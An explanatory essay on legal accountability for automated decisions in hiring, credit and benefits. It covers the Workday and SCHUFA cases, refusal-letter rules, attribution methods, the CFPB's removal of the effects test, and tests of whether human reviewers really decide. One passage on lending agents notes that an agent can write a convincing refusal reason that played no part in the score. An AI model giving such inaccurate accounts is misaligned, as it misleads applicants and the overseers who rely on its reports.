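The case against Workday began in February 2023 and is still at an early stage. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

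More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the company's arguments that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that for most of those who joined there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone, and the 2024 ruling establishes only that the law allows such a claim.

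Employers remain responsible when they use a vendor's system. Lin relied on older cases which hold that an employer cannot avoid its duties by delegating them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has gone further by statute, barring employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim since 1 October 2026.

### When a score is the decision

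European data protection law has a similar effect because its rules depend on where in the chain the decision is made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

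The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. A credit agency can say that it only produces scores and that the lender decides, and the lender can say that an employee makes the final decision. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA made the first of these arguments. It gave her the score and a general description of the method, but kept the weightings secret.

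*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) noted that *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was the Court of Justice of the European Union's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR. The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The score need not trigger the refusal automatically. Mondaq summarised the test as whether the score in fact rules the person out. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases.

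The Court was also worried that an applicant could be left with no one to ask for an explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could decline to explain its method because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a method it did not know. Lin reasoned in much the same way in Mobley, and both courts looked at what the software did in practice rather than at the title of the last person in the chain. The majority in Pintarich, by contrast, looked for a person who had reached a conclusion and found none.

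Under the ruling, an institution that automates roles one at a time can treat a decision as having moved to an earlier stage when the people at later stages almost never depart from what reaches them. Suppose a bank buys a score one year and tells underwriters to follow it in most cases the next. The underwriters keep their job title, but the decision is now made at the scoring stage, and the legal duties may move there too. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it, so a bank whose underwriters overrule the score in a fifth of cases cannot be sure whether the ruling applies. As Michalsons explained, the judgment also left the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed such scoring.

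Employing a human reviewer does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 either. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if operators accept an output mainly because a system produced it. It recommends that organisations presume this is happening wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so this is advice about good practice.

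Both the EU and the UK have moved to loosen these rules. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. A borrower who was refused a loan could no longer argue that the bank didn't need to automate the decision because it employs underwriters. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the proposal before it could take effect.

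The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with provisions that came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions on most of the legal grounds for processing personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This wording should cover decisions that a person merely rubber-stamps. But the main protection is now a right to object afterwards, so affected people must do more to protect themselves. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so UK courts may take it into account but are not bound by it.

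### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage through that defect, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the maker fails to comply or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Makers also remain liable for defects caused by updates they control.

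This has limited effect on decision chains, because the directive compensates people only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Someone refused a mortgage because of a defective scoring model therefore has no claim under it, and neither does someone whose account a platform wrongly closes. A patient whose health suffers because an insurer's software wrongly rejected a treatment might try to claim, but no court has ruled on such a case. Liability also falls mainly on the maker, so a claim against a bank that bought the model would have to rely on other rules.

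The AI Liability Directive, the Commission's 2022 companion proposal, would have helped more. It covered negligence and other fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. A rejected job applicant could have used these rules in a discrimination claim. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. Claimants must now rely on each country's ordinary rules of evidence, apart from special rights such as those in the GDPR. Negligence claims also become harder to prove as more of the relevant carelessness occurs in testing and procurement.

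### The nearest human

Automation can also leave too much blame with one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who were used to flying with a great deal of automated help, mishandled the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their skills and expectations.

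A criminal case shows the pattern, though imperfectly. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some of the blame, since American crash investigators found that she had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for weak protection against the inattention that such a job encourages. It was much easier to apply criminal law to the person in the seat, whose conduct was on video, than to a set of engineering and management choices.

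An institution that automates the work behind a signature but keeps the signatory can unintentionally create a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for errors they could not have prevented. For example, if a team leader in a benefits office signs batches of decisions without reading the files, the signature makes the team leader the obvious person to blame. Before keeping such a role, managers should check whether the person in it could prevent the errors they would answer for. If not, the institution should give that person more time and authority, or record that the managers who approved the arrangement answer for it.

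### The dispute over responsibility gaps

Philosophers disagree about Matthias's argument that learning machines create responsibility gaps because nobody fully controls them. Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it would be unfair to blame programmers who had disclosed the system's limits, or a commander whose orders did not settle what the weapon would do. Blaming the weapon would be pointless because nobody can punish it. Since Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for its deaths, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

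In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci split the problem into four gaps. A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain to others what they and the system did. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation from an official body. An *active responsibility gap* arises earlier, when designers and users are unaware of their duty to prevent harm or unable to fulfil it. They argue that a remedy for one gap may leave the others open. A compensation fund, for instance, would pay victims without explaining anything to them.

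Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise about control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that a commander who can choose whether to deploy a weapon, and whose choice makes the difference to whether it does harm, has a kind of control even without choosing each target. People already hold superiors responsible on this basis when the subordinates are human. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that people hold each other responsible in several ways, such as asking for reasons, criticising character and imposing sanctions, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. He rejects the idea that responsibility is a single thing that is either present or missing.

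In Moffatt and SCHUFA, judges held an organisation answerable without first finding a person to blame, which counts against the broad fear that no one will answer for what software does. The rulings do not settle questions of culpability. Lin's hypothetical comes closest to a culpability gap in law, and agency liability would not close it in the version where no one at the vendor knew about the screening. Himmelreich could reply that someone still chose to sell the tool without checking it. That is a fair criticism, but it is a charge of carelessness, which is a lesser wrong than deliberate discrimination.

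*Pintarich* is the best evidence of a public accountability gap, and it has little to do with machine learning. The tax office used a letter template that any of its staff could have understood. Mr Pintarich did not have the decision he thought he had because an officer did not read a letter and because two judges defined "decision" by what the officer had in mind. A legislature could close that gap by binding agencies to what their systems send out in their name.

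## Giving reasons for a refused loan when underwriting is automated

A lender that automates underwriting, the assessment of how likely an applicant is to repay, must still give reasons for refusing credit, but its staff may not know what the reasons were. Underwriting is a good test case because lenders have been automating it for almost seventy years.

### From the loan officer to the language model

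For much of the twentieth century, American loan officers interviewed applicants and judged their character as well as their income. They could call an employer about a doubtful answer, make an exception, and explain a refusal in person. They could also act on prejudice. Many lenders ignored part of a married woman's income or required her husband's signature, and applicants who suspected unfair treatment had little to examine except the officer's word.

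In 1956, William Fair and Earl Isaac founded a company that sold lenders *scorecards*. A scorecard assigns points for facts such as a clean payment record or several years in the same job, and the lender refuses applicants whose total falls below a pass mark. The scorecard took over scoring from the credit analyst, and a table that an auditor could read and apply again replaced the analyst's testimony. Loan officers still gathered the facts, and some could override the score.

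In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced software that assessed whole mortgage applications. It took over the underwriter's first decision, accepting the easier applications within minutes and referring the rest, such as those from people with complicated finances, to a person. Lenders now relied on a model that belonged to another company. Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) found in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* that such software predicted defaults more accurately than underwriters did and led to more approvals, especially for underserved groups. Freddie Mac employed some of the researchers and had an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible.

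Machine-learned models, which spread in the 2010s, removed a less visible role, that of the analyst who builds the scorecard. An analyst chooses perhaps a dozen factors and can defend each one, whereas a machine-learned model may use hundreds of variables and find combinations that nobody chose. Some online lenders also dropped the underwriter for most loans. Validators who test the model now do part of the analyst's job, and *attribution software* supplies the reasons for a refusal by estimating how much each variable contributed to it. Applicants may gain from the change. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that regulates consumer lending, published results from a comparison that the online lender Upstart had run itself. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower.

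The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 can do much of the work that automated scoring left to people. An agent can ask for missing documents, read payslips, summarise the application for an underwriter and draft the refusal letter. It replaces the loan processor who gathered the facts and the loan officer who explained the outcome. In their place, lenders use activity logs and staff who check a sample of cases. A log can show which documents the agent opened, but it is a poor substitute for an officer who would have noticed that a payslip looked wrong. The refusal letter also needs care, because an agent can write a convincing reason that played no part in the score.

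### What a refusal letter must contain

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status. Two years later it added race, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to tell refused applicants why. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send its decision. If it refuses, its *adverse action notice* must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

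The reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan must be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation, which calls references to internal policies or to a failure to reach a qualifying score "insufficient". The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

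The reasons must also come from the stage where the applicant failed. If a scorecard rejects the application, the lender gives factors from the scorecard. If the application passes the scorecard but an underwriter refuses it, the lender gives the factors that the underwriter reviewed, even if the scorecard also counted them. If the score falls between a pass and a fail and an underwriter refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that automates part of the process must therefore record where each refusal occurred.

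### A scorecard with five factors

Suppose a lender uses a five-factor scorecard with a pass mark of 200, and an applicant scores 150. The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons for refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The lender then gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as its reasons.

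| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 28 |
| Late payments | 45 | 60 | 15 | 68 | 23 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 35 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 22 | 30 | 8 | 31 | 9 |
| Recent applications for credit | 38 | 33 | −5 | 36 | −2 |
| Total | 150 | 203 | 53 | 233 | 83 |

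Comparing the applicant with people near the pass mark ranks the reasons for refusal as card use, late payments, age of oldest account and time in job. Comparing the applicant with all applicants moves the age of the oldest account up to second place. A lender that lists four reasons names the same four either way, but one that lists only two would name a different second reason depending on the comparison, and the commentary permits both letters.

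This ambiguity is small, and anyone with the table can see where it comes from. The points for each factor don't depend on the other factors, so the shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between the applicant and the comparison group. An ombudsman could also check how a change would affect the score. Bringing card use up to the near-pass average would raise the score to 175, which still fails. Doing the same for late payments and the age of the oldest account would bring it to exactly 200.

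### When the factors interact

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a machine-learned model that estimates the risk of default, and refuses anyone whose risk is 12 per cent or more. A typical approved applicant has a risk of 4 per cent. The refused applicant differs in three ways: heavy card use, a new job and several recent applications for credit.

The recent applications add 4 percentage points regardless of the other factors. Heavy card use adds 2 points by itself and a new job adds 1, but together they add 9, because the model has learned that people who use their cards heavily while changing jobs often default. The applicant's risk is therefore 17 per cent, 13 points above the typical approved applicant's. Three reasonable methods divide those 13 points differently among the three factors.

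| Method | Heavy card use | New job | Recent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each feature alone to the typical approved applicant | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Remove each feature alone from the refused applicant | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Average the effect over every order of adding the features | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The last method produces *Shapley values*, which are named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley and widely used in attribution software. Three features can be added in six orders. Heavy card use adds 2 points in three of them and 8 in the other three, for an average of 5. Shapley values always add up to the whole difference, here 13 points, whereas the first two methods give totals of 7 and 19.

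Under the first method, the letter would give recent applications for credit as the main reason for refusal. This would mislead the applicant, even though every figure behind the letter is correct. An applicant who trusted it might stop applying for credit for a year and then try again, but the risk would be 13 per cent and the lender would refuse the loan again. Reducing card use would have lowered the risk to 9 per cent, and staying longer in the job would have lowered it to 10, so either change would have led to approval.

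Shapley values do better in this example, but their ranking can change with the choice of comparison applicant. Real models are harder to explain because many of their variables overlap, so the software has to divide the credit between, say, card balances and card use. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared several attribution methods and found that they often differed on which features mattered most. The data scientists they surveyed mostly used personal rules of thumb to resolve these differences.

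Regulation B gives little guidance here. It accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two scorecard methods, but both assume that each factor has its own points. A lender can still limit its freedom to pick convenient reasons by fixing the method and the comparison group before deploying the model, and by testing on past refusals whether changing the stated factors would have altered the result. It can also choose a simpler model whose factors do not interact. That may reduce accuracy, and the lender should measure by how much before assuming that the complex model is worth using.

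### The withdrawn guidance on AI refusals

The CFPB once warned lenders about this problem in two circulars. In the first, issued in May 2022 and announced as a measure against "black-box" models (CFPB, 2022), it said that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons even when they relied on complex algorithms. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, this applied even to models so opaque that the lender could not identify the reasons. In the second (CFPB, 2023), it said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms when none of those reasons was accurate.

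The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the acting director, Russell Vought, as writing that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the Bureau should not rely on the documents during its review.

The duty to give reasons did not depend on the circulars. Regulation B and its commentary still require specific, accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. A lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone still breaks the rule, and the applicant can sue. But lenders have less to fear from the CFPB than they did in 2023, and few refused applicants could prove by themselves that a lender's plausible reason was false.

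### The federal effects test

An applicant whose refusal letter correctly lists heavy card use as the reason still cannot tell whether the lender's model refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants who would have repaid just as reliably. Detecting that kind of unfairness requires comparing decisions across many applicants.

From 1977, Regulation B addressed such patterns through the *effects test*, the lending version of disparate impact. A lender could defend a practice that harmed a protected group if the practice met a legitimate business need and no less harmful practice could meet that need as well.

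The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a final rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The regulation now says that the Act does not provide for such a test. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it with that intention. Orrick (2026) notes that the rule also expanded the official interpretations on credit scoring systems. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the duty to send reasons did not change.

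The legal dispute is mainly about the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that the Supreme Court has accepted claims based on discriminatory effects under housing and age-discrimination statutes because those statutes contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The CFPB found no such phrase in the Act and concluded that Congress had prohibited only intentional discrimination. It also raised the constitutional concern, described in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, that fear of liability may push lenders to balance their approvals by race. Consumer Finance Monitor, an industry blog that welcomed the rule, argues that it lets lenders adopt advanced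 models with more confidence.

Opponents reply that courts and agencies read the Act the other way for about fifty years, and that Congress repeatedly amended it without changing that reading. NCLC also cites a Senate report as evidence that Congress had in mind *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. The CFPB's textual argument has some force. Husch Blackwell notes that a federal appeals court in Washington had already noticed the missing phrase, though it left the question open. But no appeals court has definitively rejected disparate-impact claims under the Act, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

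Fair-housing campaigners sued in Washington in May 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court has decided whether the rule is valid.

The rule matters more as lenders remove people from loan decisions. People who discriminate on purpose often leave evidence. In 2023 the CFPB penalised Citibank after finding that employees had singled out credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent and had hidden this behind false reasons for refusal. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* describes how internal messages exposed the pretexts. A model produces no such messages, and it may have learned a discriminatory pattern that nobody at the lender wanted or noticed.

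The effects test could deal with that case because it does not require proof of intent. It also suits software well, because an auditor can rerun a model on last year's applications, which is impossible with human underwriters. The auditor can then compare refusal rates between groups and see what changes when a suspect variable is removed. Under the CFPB's reading, the lender would not have broken the Act even if the auditor proved that a disparity was large and avoidable.

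Supporters can fairly point out that a lender that deliberately uses a proxy remains liable, and that the rule lets lenders keep monitoring their results, as careful ones probably will. But under the Bureau's reading, a lender that finds a disparity has no duty to correct it, and a lender that would rather not monitor its results has less reason to start. Outsiders will also have less data on small-business credit because, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule of 1 May 2026 removed the reasons for refusal from what lenders must report.

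### State law and the Earnest settlement

The effects test survives in other laws. The federal Fair Housing Act still applies it to mortgages and other loans secured on a home, although the housing department has proposed to repeal its regulation on the test. Some state laws cover more kinds of lending. New Jersey's regulations expressly apply disparate impact to lending, and Consumer Finance Monitor lists Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois among the states whose regulators may continue to bring such cases. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful in that state. The gap is therefore widest for credit cards, car loans and personal loans in states without such laws.

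In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used automated underwriting. She alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms. She also alleged that an automatic rule rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. According to the state, Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for its decisions.

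Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested these allegations. The settlement required it to adopt written policies for its models, test the models for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. The state did not need to show that anyone at Earnest had meant to harm Black or Hispanic applicants. A refused applicant could learn from an individual letter that their college counted against them without learning whom else the college variable affected.

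### What bank examiners expect

Bank regulators examine the same models for a different reason, to check whether a bank understands them well enough to avoid losing money. From 2011 their main document was SR 11-7, guidance on how banks should build, test and monitor models. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

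The new guidance keeps the useful idea of *effective challenge*, which means that experts independent of a model's developers examine it critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The guidance also applies to vendors' models. Even if a bank never sees a vendor's code, sound practice includes understanding the model's design and data and checking its predictions against what borrowers did.

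The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although the agencies can still act on broken laws or unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that replaces its loan processors with agents therefore has federal guidance for the model that scores the application but not for the agents that supply the facts and write the letter, and has to rely on its own risk management for those. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes a similar complaint about agents.

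The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. It also said that the banking agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. Their decisions will not by themselves apply to the many online lenders that are not banks.

### Explanation and human review in Europe

European law entitles applicants to more explanation than an American refusal letter contains. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

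The Court had already held in SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. It now held that the person affected can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In the model with three interacting features, this would mean telling the applicant that lower card use would have led to approval. That is more useful than giving only "card use" as the reason, though the lender would still have to choose which of several possible changes to mention.

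Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore examine the weightings even if the applicant never sees them. National law cannot bar access in every case that involves a trade secret.

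The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, adds a right to human intervention. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the consumer about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment. The directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

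The word "involves" makes this right broader than the GDPR's Article 22, which is limited to solely automated decisions, so a lender cannot avoid the directive by having an employee approve each refusal. But the same lender conducts the review, and the directive does not specify how long the reviewer must spend on a case or how much of the file they must read.

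## Testing whether the human reviewer still decides

A right to human review gives little protection if the reviewer approves whatever arrives, which can happen without any AI. In about half of American states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home. Lenders usually proved the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who claimed personal knowledge of the loan. In 2010 it became widely known that Jeffrey Stephan, a team leader at GMAC Mortgage, had admitted to borrowers' lawyers that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. That is roughly one per working minute, far too many for him to have known the loans personally. Employees at other mortgage companies had done the same, and the practice became known as *robo-signing*.

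The companies maintained that most of the debts were real and most of the figures correct. Even if that was true, the people who signed the affidavits could not have known it. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. A robo-signed affidavit looked exactly like one from an employee who had read the file, and the difference came out only when lawyers asked a signatory how he worked. An institution that automates the work behind a signature can test its reviewers to find out sooner whether they still check what they sign.

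### Five conditions for a meaningful review

Lawmakers often require human review without saying what counts as review. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of those seven defines the word precisely. Together, the seven suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all other relevant evidence.

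An institution can make the word testable by splitting it into five conditions and measuring each one.

| Condition | What the institution needs to know | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the reviewer see the evidence behind the recommendation? | Share of cases in which the reviewer opened the source documents; a few questions about the file afterwards |
| Time | Is there enough time for a proper review? | Minutes that careful reviewers need on a random sample, compared with minutes available per case |
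| Competence | Could the reviewer reach the right result alone? | Score on closed cases with known answers and no recommendation shown |
| Authority | Can the reviewer change the result without permission or penalty? | What happened after recent overrides: how many stood, how much extra work they caused, who objected |
| Independence | Does the reviewer's judgment rest on the case? | Decisions on the same files with opposite recommendations; a check of targets and bonuses |

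Review time is the easiest condition to check. Some average times are short enough to show that the reviewer is not really deciding, such as the 1.2 seconds reported for claim reviews at the insurer Cigna or the 20 seconds reported for some approvals of military targets. A longer average is much weaker evidence that the reviewer does decide, because someone can spend five minutes on a file without looking at the part that matters.

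Human reviewers often have formal authority that they can't use in practice. The EDPS describes a Polish system that, from 2014 to 2019, sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Asking these advisers what powers they had would have been misleading unless someone also asked what happened when they used them.

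Human reviewers can lose their independence even if nobody forbids them to exercise it. Under Robodebt, according to the EDPS, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with about 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

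An institution can measure reviewers' independence directly by showing each of a set of closed files to some reviewers with a recommendation to approve and to others with a recommendation to refuse. If 30 per cent of reviewers refuse in the first group and 70 per cent in the second, the recommendation strongly influences their decisions. Some difference is reasonable, because a good model's recommendation is evidence. But in a clear case, the recommendation should have little effect on a reviewer who has read the file.

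### When decisions arrive faster than people can check them

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) offer a simple model of what happens when reviewers have too little time. They consider software companies where AI agents write code changes and a person must approve each one before it goes live. Decisions that need approval arrive at a rate G, and people can properly verify them at a rate H. A company can increase G almost without limit by running more agents in parallel, but H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.

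In the model, verifying a decision requires working out what went into it, how that led to the result and how it might be wrong. A reviewer has the *capacity* to answer for a decision only if they can do this in the time available. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when an institution has acted on a decision and nobody had both this capacity and the authority to approve it.

If G is no greater than H, reviewers can understand what they approve. As G rises above H, each decision gets less time. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that at some ratio of G to H, τ (tau), the time falls below the minimum needed to understand a decision. Once G exceeds τ × H, reviewers rely on substitutes for understanding, such as a row of green ticks from automated tests. The approval log records the same event whether or not the reviewer understood the decision, so it does not show the change.

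Suppose an office has 40 reviewers, each with 390 minutes a day for reviewing, and a proper review takes 6 minutes. Then:

H = 40 × 390 ÷ 6 = 2,600 cases a day

If 12,000 cases arrive each day, G is about 4.6 times H, and the average case gets 1.3 minutes. Reviewing every case properly would take 185 people. The 40 reviewers cannot make up the difference by being more diligent, so a manager who reminds them to read carefully has misunderstood the problem.

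Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure τ. They say that it varies with the difficulty of the decisions, the reviewers' expertise and their tools, and that their argument requires only that it exists. The argument is convincing at the extremes, since nobody can understand a loan file in two seconds. Their claim that verification collapses at the threshold instead of fading gradually is less convincing, because the office could give 30 seconds to most cases and the full 6 minutes to those that look doubtful. About 1,745 cases a day would then get a proper review, which is worthwhile if reviewers can pick out the right ones in 30 seconds. But they would still be signing more than 10,000 decisions a day that they had barely read.

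Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated checks can make matters worse, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the work. They seem right about responsibility, but an institution may still want the checks because they catch errors. They see three ways to avoid the problem. The institution can slow the flow of decisions to what people can verify. It can make someone answerable for whole batches, or for the system, instead of individual cases. Or it can let the system decide and accept liability for the results. Each has drawbacks, and they think most organisations drift into a responsibility vacuum because keeping individual signatures lets them avoid choosing.

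### Override rates and planted errors

Many institutions point to the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, as evidence that people are still deciding. A low rate is ambiguous. Imagine two offices that each override 2 per cent of 10,000 recommendations. In one, the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the reviewers catch almost every error. In the other, the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the reviewers catch a tenth of the errors, so 1,800 wrong decisions go out. The rate comes from three quantities that the institution usually does not know:

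override rate = (e × d) + ((1 − e) × f)

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers change, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that they change. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure alone cannot show whether the officers were judging each case or deferring to the system.

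A high override rate does not prove good judgment either. Green cites evidence that American judges often override risk scores to detain defendants whose scores favored release, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, a study of 227 radiologists found that AI assistance brought no average improvement in accuracy because the doctors gave too little weight to good advice.

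A *seeded-error test* measures *d* directly. The institution takes closed cases whose right answers it knows, attaches wrong recommendations, and places them unmarked in the reviewers' queue. It then counts how many the reviewers correct and removes the planted cases before they can affect anyone. Airport security uses a version called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners at once whether they caught them.

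Suppose the office plants 200 errors over a month and its reviewers catch 58. The detection rate is 29 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 23 to 35 per cent. Suppose the same reviewers also override 2 per cent of the 12,000 real recommendations each day, or 240. If those overrides are all correct and real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones, the model is making about 830 errors a day (240 ÷ 0.29). About 590 of them get through, with a range of 450 to 800. Managers could not have estimated this from the override rate alone. But 200 errors among 40 reviewers is only five each, so the test can assess the office but provides almost no information about any one reviewer.

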